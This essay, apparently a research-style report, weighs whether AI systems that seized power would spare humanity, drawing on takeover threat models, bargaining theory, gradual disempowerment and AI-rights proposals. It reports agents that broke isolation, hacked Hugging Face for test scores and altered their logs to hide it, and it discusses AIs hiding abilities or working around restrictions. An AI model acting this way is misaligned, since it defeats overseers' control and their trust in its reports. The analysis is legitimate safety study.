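*Serious Games* (2025) suggests treating such contests as a "war of attrition", in which both sides lose more the longer they hold out, and the last to give up wins. How long each side holds out depends on how much it values the prize and how much loss it can bear. The paper suggests that repeated contests could lead to conventions for sharing resources. Such conventions seem most likely between sides that can hold out for similar lengths of time. A machine that could switch itself off for a century could outlast people, who need to eat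 every day, so it would have little reason to compromise with them.

### The price of sparing Earth

If machines eventually collected energy from the whole Sun, leaving Earth its sunlight would cost them very little. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the planet's radius, *R*, out of a sphere whose radius is the distance to the Sun, *d*. Its share of the Sun's output is:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.37\times10^6)^2}{4\,(1.50\times10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

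Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The bodies of eight billion people, at 100 watts each, use 800 billion watts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a very slight concern for people could save them, because sparing them would take so little of an AI's resources. He made the argument in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on all sorts of things it hardly cares about. He thinks the preferences of AIs will probably be as messy as those of humans,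 so it would be strange to feel sure that they included no concern at all for the civilisation that made them.

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the main drawback of keeping people alive would be a delay, probably of less than a month, because machines would have to build more carefully. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over roughly ten billion years, and a month is about one part in 120 billion of that. He estimates that the machines would lose well under a billionth of everything they could ever reach.

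In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had would be $77. Arnault could afford to send a stranger $77, but he would not do so unless he wanted to. Similarly, an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors, and would be slightly worse off if it did. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could trade for the sunlight.

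This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system is enough to keep people safe, but a weaker one to Christiano, who agrees that an AI would need some concern for people and disagrees about how likely that is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as full alignment, which means making its goals match what people intend. He adds that an AI with a slight liking for something like humans might replace them with a version it liked better. Christiano's evidence is that people, the only example of highly intelligent minds, care a little about many weaker creatures. A single example is weak evidence, but Soares has no example of an intelligent mind that lacks such concern.

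An AI that cares slightly about people might not give them even a small share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe is several galaxies. An AI that wanted as many of something as possible would highly value several galaxies' worth of it, and its slight concern for people might not outweigh that. Christiano's argument works best for an AI that cares less about each extra galaxy as it gets more of them.

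### When Earth is most of what machines have

Leaving Earth to humans would take this small a share of the machines' resources only at the end of the expansion. At the beginning, Earth is all they have. Its share falls to a half when they collect as much sunlight in space as falls on Earth, to about a thousandth after the total has doubled ten times, and to about a billionth after thirty doublings. Even if the total doubled every year, Earth would be a valuable part of it for a decade or more.

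A patient AI with no rivals could ignore this, because a short delay would matter little compared with everything it expected to own in the end. But Greenblatt lists three ways slight concern could fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing each other. Or the AI might never get round to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations.

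Racing is probably the most serious of these dangers. If two AIs own equal industries that double in size every year, and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If the industries double every month, the same pause leaves it half its rival's size, and it could lose everything. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long fight, which would remove this danger but leave people dependent on the winner.

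An AI might also kill people because they could build a second superintelligence to oppose it. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano answers that a powerful AI could guard against people for less than a trillionth of its resources, though a weaker one might not be able to. This is another reason the early period would be the most dangerous.

Greenblatt roughly guesses an 85% chance that AIs that seized power would want, at least slightly, to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that they would want this enough to do it. Including other dangers, such as fighting during the takeover, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction overall, with about half of all people dying on average. These numbers are opinions, and a commenter on his post put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Greenblatt also warns that an AI with very little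 concern might keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Those people would survive but have no control over anything outside the shelter.

### Waste heat, land and a blocked Sun

Machines could boil the oceans without meaning any harm, because almost all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts. Six doublings would bring that to about 1,300 trillion, or 2.5 watts for every square metre of the planet. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and warms the Earth by roughly 3°C, so this much waste heat would warm it by nearly 2°C. Energy use would reach that level in six years if it doubled every year, the rate NASA's planners imagined for their lunar factory. About four more doublings could start a runaway greenhouse effect.

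These figures apply to energy from fusion, nuclear fission or power stations in space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they need land. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre on average. Solar farms covering all the world's farmland, about 48 million square kilometres, would supply 24 times the energy people use today. Machines could use deserts and the sea first, but their demand would reach that level in fewer than five doublings.

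An AI would have less reason to burn the living world for fuel, and would find it worthwhile only if it needed energy very quickly. All the plants, animals and microbes on Earth contain about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day and a half.

If an AI enclosed the Sun with a swarm of collectors, the Earth could go dark but stay warm, whereas Soares writes that it would freeze. The collectors would have to get rid of their own heat, and if they lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated it evenly in all directions, the planet would receive about as much warmth as before. That warmth would arrive as infrared, which plants cannot live on, so crops would die.

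Even if the machines left a gap in the swarm for sunlight, infrared from the swarm would also reach the Earth. The planet would receive about twice as much heat as today, which would eventually boil the oceans. To prevent this, the machines would have to aim their waste heat away from the Earth or put up a shield. The gap would also have to be large, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. A swarm at Mercury's distance would need to leave open about one part in 75,000 of its area, though collectors further out could catch the light that missed the Earth. A civilisation that ran on a star could do all of this with a small share of its resources, but only if somebody cared enough to do it.

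### What human-caused extinctions suggest

People have already caused many extinctions by accident, as Schmidhuber acknowledged in The Hindu. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists roughly 900 species that have died out since 1500. People hunted some of them to extinction, but many others died out because people cleared forests or brought rats and cats to islands.

Frogs are a poor example for his argument. In 2023 Jennifer Luedtke and colleagues found that about 41% of amphibian species were at risk of extinction. Trade has helped spread a deadly skin fungus around the world, though hardly anyone involved wanted to harm frogs. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the fungus to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct.

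People cared a little about these animals, but that did not save them. The Paulson Institute and its partners estimated in 2020 that the world spends $124 billion to $143 billion a year on protecting nature. That is more than a thousandth of the world's income, and over a million times the share that Greenblatt thinks machines would need to spend on people. It is not enough, because people and wild animals want much of the same land. Human history is therefore a better guide to what happens while machines still depend on Earth than to what happens once they own the solar system.

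The comparison has other limits. Most species have survived people so far, and many of those that died out lived on a single island or in one small area. Humans live on every continent, eat almost anything, and can notice a danger and organise against it. These strengths would help against a local threat, such as losing farmland in one region, but much less against a change to the whole planet.

Living things have caused a change like that before. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen, a waste product of microbial photosynthesis, began to build up in the air. It was poisonous to much of the life at the time, though the fossil record is too poor for us to tell how many species it killed. Some descendants of those oxygen-sensitive organisms still live in mud, deep water and the guts of animals, where the oxygen does not reach them.

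## Whether machines would go on needing people

People would be safer if machines had their own reasons to keep them alive. In *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard, James Lovelock argued that machines would have such reasons. Lovelock was the British scientist who proposed that living things help regulate the Earth's climate.

### Lovelock's argument from climate

Lovelock uses "cyborgs" to mean future electronic beings that are as self-sufficient as people but made of engineered materials. In an extract from his book, Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he argues that electronic life has to descend from organic life because it cannot arise directly from a planet's chemicals. He expects cyborgs will soon think thousands of times faster than people but still need humans and other organic life, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and living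 things help keep the Earth cool. He therefore expects that Gaia, his name for the Earth and its life as a single self-regulating system, "will keep the peace" between cyborgs and humans.

Nature does not make ultrafine wires of pure metal, as Lovelock pointed out in Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, and every computer so far has come from human industry. But this origin does not mean machines will always need people, just as grown children can live without their parents. Machines rely on people today to run the mines and chip plants, and that reliance would end if machines learned to run them.

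Lovelock bases his figure for speed on a comparison of nerves with copper wire, which he says carries signals about 10,000 times as fast. The real ratio is over a million, but the speed of thought depends on much more than wiring. Greater speed would make people less useful as partners, because to a mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as ours, waiting a minute for a person's answer would feel like a week.

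It would also make the danger from the Sun seem remote. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years, which such a mind would experience as a trillion years. Lovelock accepted, when he spoke to Powell in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that cyborgs might not worry about a future that seemed so distant.

Plants and microbes cool the planet by speeding up the weathering of rock, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. In 1989 David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk calculated that the Earth would be 15 to 45°C warmer without life, depending on how much life speeds up weathering. The average temperature could then reach 60°C, too hot for people but not for silicon chips. Machines that stayed on Earth would still have reason to prevent a runaway greenhouse effect, which would make the planet too hot for ordinary chips.

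They could do this without forests, though. Lovelock himself suggested that cyborgs might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight. To block 1% of it, a sunshade between the Earth and the Sun would need an area of about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Mongolia, but the machines would have 100 million years to build it. Lovelock also said they might eventually move away, although he thought nowhere else in the solar system was better than Earth. That claim is doubtful for machines that need no air or water.

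The argument is weakest where it moves from living things in general to humans. Lovelock told Science Focus that plants have to stay because something must turn sunlight into food, and that humans contribute intelligence. But cyborgs would have plenty of intelligence themselves. The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* quotes his prediction that they will be "eager to maintain our species as collaborators", just after he says organic life is the means of cooling the Earth. Forests and algae could cool it without people, and probably better, since people are now heating the planet.

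A shared need would not guarantee peace either. Every country needs a stable climate, yet countries still burn coal and go to war. A country gets all the benefit of its own power stations and suffers only part of the damage, and competing machines could be in the same position. Lovelock was otherwise optimistic, but he thought letting adaptive computer systems evolve on military equipment was potentially the deadliest idea yet for replacing organic life.

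Lovelock promised less than "Gaia will keep the peace" suggests. He wrote that cyborgs would need the organic world "initially at least", and he hoped humans would have a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. In the later stages, as Powell summarizes them, AIs could remake the planet to suit themselves, in ways that might kill us. Lovelock's argument gives machines a reason to protect plants and microbes for a while, which would benefit people, but it doesn't give them a lasting reason to protect people.

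### What trade with machines would guarantee

Machines might also need people for an economic reason. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. This principle, called comparative advantage, also applies to a person and a machine.

| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 designs |
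| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a design |

The machine is 1,000 times better than the person at making designs and 50 times better at making meals. The machine could make ten designs in the time it takes to make a meal, while the person could make only half a design in the time they take to make a meal. Both gain if the person trades meals to the machine for more than half a design and less than ten designs each.

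Suppose the price is five designs and the person sells ten meals. The meals take five hours to make and bring in 50 designs, which the person would have needed 50 hours to produce. The machine pays 50 designs for meals that would have cost it 100. (A machine does not eat, but its owner does, and meals can stand for any job at which people are less badly outclassed.)

People could therefore still find work even if machines were better at everything, but the work might not pay enough to live on. An hour of human work is worth at most 20 designs, the number the machine would forgo by making two meals itself. The machine can produce 20 designs in 72 seconds, so a person's hourly wage cannot be more than the price of 72 seconds of machine time. That limit is $20 if an hour of machine time costs $1,000, and 20 cents if it costs $10.

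Competition would tend to push that price down. In Ricardo's example each country had a fixed number of workers, but factories can keep building machines as long as each one earns more than it costs.

The person could stop trading and eat two home-made meals for every hour of work, but the ingredients take land and energy to produce. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would supply very roughly 20 kilowatts, enough to run 20 high-end AI chips. If the chips earned more than the crops, a landlord would make more money by evicting the farmer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that competition for land, energy and raw materials could put necessities out of people's reach even while the economy grew. Comparative advantage shows only that people do better by trading than by working alone with the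 same resources, not that they will keep those resources.

Even so, wages need not fall soon. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI works alongside people. With the model's standard settings, 10% more AI raises real wages but lowers workers' share of income from 53% to about 52.5%. Real wages would fall if AI were a close enough substitute for people.

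In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, so the people who can do them become more valuable. Once machines can do nearly all of the tasks, they compete with people for the remaining work.

### Horses, property and votes

Something similar happened to horses. The number of working horses in Britain kept growing long after the first railways, partly because goods still had to get to and from the stations. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, it peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, then fell below two million by 1924 as engines took over the remaining work. Clark explains that horses could still have found jobs at a low enough price, but that price would not have covered their feed, so comparative advantage did not save them.

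The best reply to the comparison with horses is that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. Suppose AI made the American economy ten times as large and wages disappeared. Wages and benefits are now about half of national income, so a tax of about 5% on the new economy would replace them. If people owned the machines, they could be far richer than they are now without working.

However, the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares, and most people in the world own hardly any. People with few or no shares would need governments to tax the owners and distribute the money, including to people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. Owners would depend on governments too. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but somebody who lives on shares and has no skill that anyone will pay for could lose everything at once.

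### Gradual disempowerment

Property and votes have value only if institutions respect them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments could all stop serving people even if there is no attack and no AI tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

People partly control these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence the institutions just by doing the work, because an economy or an army that depends on people has to keep them alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

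A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to rivals that let faster AIs decide. People would also have less reason to spend years learning skills that machines might soon have, which would give companies still more reason to use machines.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs produced and passed on most of what people read and watched, such an ideology could keep spreading.

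Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and work as officials, and even a dictator needs people as police. A government that got its money from AI companies and used machines as soldiers and officials would have much less to fear from its citizens. These changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could pay for lobbying and persuasion, and the laws they won could make them richer.

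In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy, and might eventually die out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent the problem, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

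*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, describes how more and more of the economy could move away from what people want even while people still work in it. This could happen if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone but produced work that reflected human values less well.

People can let a machine make decisions without losing control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets an AI run its power grid has kept control if it can still change the AI's instructions or replace it.

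Oil-rich countries are a partial test of the argument about governments, because their governments can also raise money without taxing many workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But in a 2011 study that tracked countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This evidence is mildly reassuring, but even the richest oil state still needs people as soldiers, officials and police.

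### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios like this leave out organised resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to threatening changes.

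People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of being replaced could similarly cause a political upheaval before machines could replace most people. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

This is a good reason to doubt the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might not work. Still, people's power to resist would shrink as machines improved, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. An upheaval could also end badly for the people who started it.

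*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is more hopeful. It argues that a slow danger, unlike a sudden takeover, would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI, unless that AI was badly misaligned. It also argues that handing a decision to AI isn't always a loss. An aligned AI might decide much better than people do and give them more effective control over what happens, so refusing to hand decisions over could be a serious mistake.

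British history offers some support to both sides. The country's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects, so formal power can last long after real power is gone. But people noticed when the kings were losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II had to flee the country.

If AIs reliably obeyed their owners, some humans would still be in charge. The danger would then be rule by a small group that, unlike past ruling groups, did not need anyone else's work. Other people would have good reason to secure legal protection early, while employers and governments still depended on them.

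### Workers' share of income

If machines are making people less necessary, workers should be getting a smaller share of income, and in the United States they are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output at 52.8% for businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the highest share as 66.2%, at the end of 1960.

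In the third quarter, pay and benefits also fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that this could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in labour's share of income so far. The American decline began decades before chatbots, and *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) describes similar declines in major European countries and China since the 1980s. Economists have blamed earlier automation, outsourcing and the growing power of large firms. In American manufacturing, labour's share rose by 3 percentage points at a typical firm but fell by 20 points overall, because production shifted to firms that paid workers a smaller share of their income.

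*Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a similar view from the economist Gregory Daco. He thinks the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom, but he sees no reason why workers’ share should stop falling at 50%. American output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as the average since 1947, so AI has not yet produced an unusual surge.

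The change is also slow worldwide. *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (UN News, 2024) reports that the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) found that output per hour rose by 58% between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose by 53%. If the American labour share kept falling at its average pace since 1960, about 0.2 percentage points a year, it would take more than 250 years to reach zero. The ILO also expected global unemployment to stay at about 4.9% this year (Lennon, 2026).

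But a slow decline so far is weak evidence of what would happen once machines could do most jobs. The number of working horses in Britain was still rising 70 years after the first passenger railways.

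## Agreements, rights and machines built to care

Machines may not need humans for long, so humans might have to arrange coexistence. They could make a deal with the machines while each side still has something to offer, or try to build machines that want to look after humans.

### Why rivals usually do better with a deal

Wars are expensive, so two rational rivals should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagined two rivals dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

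More generally, two rivals A and B both prefer a deal to a war if A's share of the prize, *x*, falls in this range:

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

Here *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c<sub>A</sub>* and *c<sub>B</sub>* are what each side would lose by fighting, as shares of the prize. Suppose A is an AI that is certain to win. If it would lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting, it should still accept a deal that leaves people a little less than 20%. If it would lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to leave them anything.

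Two sides can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to bluff, so one of them may demand too much. An AI that hid its abilities during testing would create this problem.

A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a deal. If a surprise attack in the $100 example won three times in four, striking first would be worth $55 to either side. Each side would then need at least $55 to keep the peace, and together that is more than the $100 available.

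Shifting power is probably the biggest obstacle to a deal between people and AI. Suppose they divide $100 a year for 20 years, and a war would cost each side $200. People have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth $1,400 to them. If they wait, the machines will have to leave them only $180, the amount a later war would be worth to them. Even if the machines hand over the whole $100 this year, people get only $280 by waiting.

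If the machines promised people $1,500 over the 20 years, both sides would do better than in a war, but the machines could break the promise next year. Fearon points out that the side that is losing power may attack even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders were willing to risk war partly because Russia was becoming stronger. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have made it keep that promise.

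People would be the side losing power. For them, acting early might mean only switching off a system or refusing to build it, which would be far less damaging than a war. Fearon also mentions a peaceful solution, in which the rising side limits its new strength or gives some of it to its rival.

### Salib and Goldstein's contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their aim is to keep humans safe, whether or not AIs are conscious, and they note that companies already have these rights.

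Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company can delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, so an AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and the AI can each leave the other alone or attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently. In each pair of payoffs, people's comes first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
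|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is always better for the AI too, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

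A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be switched off would not be reliable either, since people could withdraw it whenever they liked.

But courts can enforce small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it wished. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than 5,000, the most an attack could bring.

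| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People trade | 0 and 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these cases could cheaply do all of the other's work, whereas advanced machines might cheaply do all human work.

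### When trade would not keep the peace

In the second table, trading is the better choice only for a side that expects the other to trade too. The chance that the other side will trade has to be above one in two if long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, but only above one in six if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides could still attack out of fear, but argue that granting the rights would help prevent this by showing that people intended to cooperate.

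The model also values every trade equally, however far in the future it is. Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades are worth only 3,000 in total, even if they never end, and attacking remains the better choice. A 0.1% chance that each trade will be the last has the same effect.

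Fearon describes a similar problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Expecting to meet repeatedly does not make them safe, because the one who is shot first cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade can make a partner worth more alive than dead. Their answer depends on people continuing to produce something that machines value more than the land and energy people use, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that they will.

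A much stronger machine would have little reason to keep its side of the bargain. Salib and Goldstein agree that giving rights to an AI would not save humanity if the AI could defeat us with almost no loss to itself: "We are dead either way." Their proposal is meant for AIs of roughly human ability, though they think it could work for some that are far more capable.

The rights would come with duties meant to keep AIs from becoming too strong. AIs could not buy weapons, invest in political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy, and they might have to give regulators copies of their weights.

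People could also make an attack more damaging to the machines themselves. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt machines much more than people. In Fearon's model, the machines should be willing to leave people a larger share if they would lose more by fighting. But the machines would also have a reason to disable the system first, and it could go off by accident.

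Rights could make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to grow until people no longer posed a threat to it. Salib and Goldstein think the benefits would probably outweigh this danger, because in their model war is almost certain without rights. That assumption is doubtful. If people could control such AIs for decades without granting them rights, letting them own property might create a new danger.

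The proposal could still be useful for a while. An AI that can earn computing time openly has less reason to steal it or to hide what it wants, and the delay would give people more time to learn how to build safer machines.

### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks treating AIs as if they had rights would make them more dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AIs are not conscious. He also argues that if an AI is trained to believe that it might be conscious and that people owe it something, it may be impossible to control.

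Suleyman mainly criticizes Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes the values it should have and says that its moral status is deeply uncertain. Suleyman calls this circular because Claude learns to express uncertainty about whether it matters morally, and people then treat what it says as evidence that it might.

In October, Anthropic banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), Suleyman told a podcast that promising during training to protect a model's welfare is "setting things up to be extremely difficult to control".

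Suleyman's essay describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents were trying to get the highest score on a test. Each was supposed to be isolated, but they built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to score better. They also altered their logs to hide this. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had imprisoned them unfairly.

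The agents did all this for a test score, so denying that AIs have rights is not enough to keep them under control, though a sense of injustice might well have made the agents harder to stop. Researchers could test Suleyman's claim more directly by training two otherwise identical models, telling only one of them that its welfare matters, and comparing how often each resists correction.

His argument is also stronger against protecting AI welfare than against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which does not require anyone to tell an AI that it can suffer. They would answer that an AI with no legal way to pursue its goals has more reason to fight. Still, owning property would give an AI more power to resist its makers, whatever it believed about itself.

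### Hinton's machine mothers

A deal protects people only while the machines would lose something by breaking it. Machines that cared about people might protect them even when people had nothing left to offer.

Hinton proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected any smart AI agent to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He therefore thought developers should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like a mother's instincts. He said a baby and its mother are the only example we have of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one.

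"If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," Geoffrey Hinton said, according to Entrepreneur. He also admitted that he did not know how to build a parental instinct into a machine. In September 2026 he said that current systems still mainly pursued whatever goals people gave them, rather than looking after people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

A baby can influence its mother because millions of years of evolution shaped her to respond to it. The instinct still sometimes fails, and some mammals abandon or eat their young when food is short. A mother also makes nearly all the decisions. Babies eventually grow up and take over, but people might never catch up with the machines, so humanity could survive in comfort without ever regaining control.

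The best argument for Hinton's idea is that real care would tend to preserve itself. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop caring, because she would expect the child to suffer. A machine that cared about people would likewise have a reason to keep that concern when it rewrote its own code. This partly answers the doubt Hinton raised in Tenerife, as EconoTimes reported, about whether such concern would last. But the machine could still lose its concern by accident, and a machine with a harmful goal would have the same reason to preserve that goal.

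### Whether training can produce care

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers want. Training adjusts billions of weights until the AI's behaviour scores well, without anyone writing goals into the program. Many different goals could lead to the same behaviour. An AI that cares about people and one that only wants high scores might act identically in training, but very differently once the second had enough power to get high scores in some other way.

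They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. People ended up wanting sweet food and sex rather than as many descendants as possible. Once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

The comparison with evolution may be too pessimistic. Unlike evolution, developers can decide in advance what to teach an AI and try again if the result is bad, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Today's AI models usually do what people ask, so training must be getting fairly close to the intended behaviour. Even an approximate result might be enough, since machines would eventually give up very little by sparing the Earth.

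Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can learn from their mistakes only while an AI is too weak to stop them. The first AI strong enough to take over would face a situation that no earlier test had reproduced, and developers might not get a second try. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether good behaviour in weak systems would carry over to strong ones.

More testing would help only up to a point. If an AI behaved well in a million independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million. At a billion decisions a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes the AI behaves the same way when it knows nobody is testing it.

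### What the evidence from 2026 shows

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents doing research at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small models. If AI can do more of this work, safety research might keep up better with the systems it studies. But those agents could measure whether each change had helped, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI would keep caring about people once it no longer had to obey them.

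In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes oversight harder and weakens the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, which relies on developers being able to find out what training has produced.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in 2026 in which their AI systems took actions nobody had intended, sometimes by working around restrictions. These cases show that training does not yet reliably make agents respect limits that get in the way of a task. They are poor evidence that AIs are hostile to people, because most of the agents seem to have been trying to finish the work they were given.

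None of these systems could have overpowered humanity, so their behaviour cannot show what a far stronger system would do. The failures are still a warning, since the same conduct would do more harm in a more capable system. It is harder to generalise from the successes, because a stronger system that understood its tests well enough could pass them without sharing its developers' aims.

### Whether a good arrangement could last for millennia

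Even a small risk of failure adds up over thousands of years. If an arrangement has a 1% chance of breaking down each century, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance, it would need a risk of about 0.1% each century. The alliance between England and Portugal, often called the oldest still in force, dates only from the fourteenth century.

The odds are much better if the risk keeps falling. If it were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the arrangement would have about a 98% chance of lasting indefinitely. Risk might fall this way if each generation of machines helped make the next one safer, but nobody knows whether that would happen.

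Machines have an advantage over human institutions because a machine could pass its concern for people to its successors unchanged, whereas every new judge or official has to learn the rules again. But copying would also preserve mistakes, so if the first machines had a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, their successors could enforce it for thousands of years.

Machines that continue to learn are also likely to change how they understand their goals. They might keep the instruction "look after people" word for word but come to count uploads or simulated humans as people, and let the biological species die out. Letting living people correct the machines would be one safeguard, but it would work only if the machines still accepted correction after becoming much stronger.

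Competition would be most dangerous early on, when caring for people takes a large share of the machines' resources. Suppose one group of machines gives up 1% of its growth to protect people and a rival gives up nothing. After the rival has doubled in size 100 times, it will be twice as large as the first group. If protecting people took only a billionth of the first group's growth, the rival would need a billion doublings to get that far ahead, and would run out of matter long before then.

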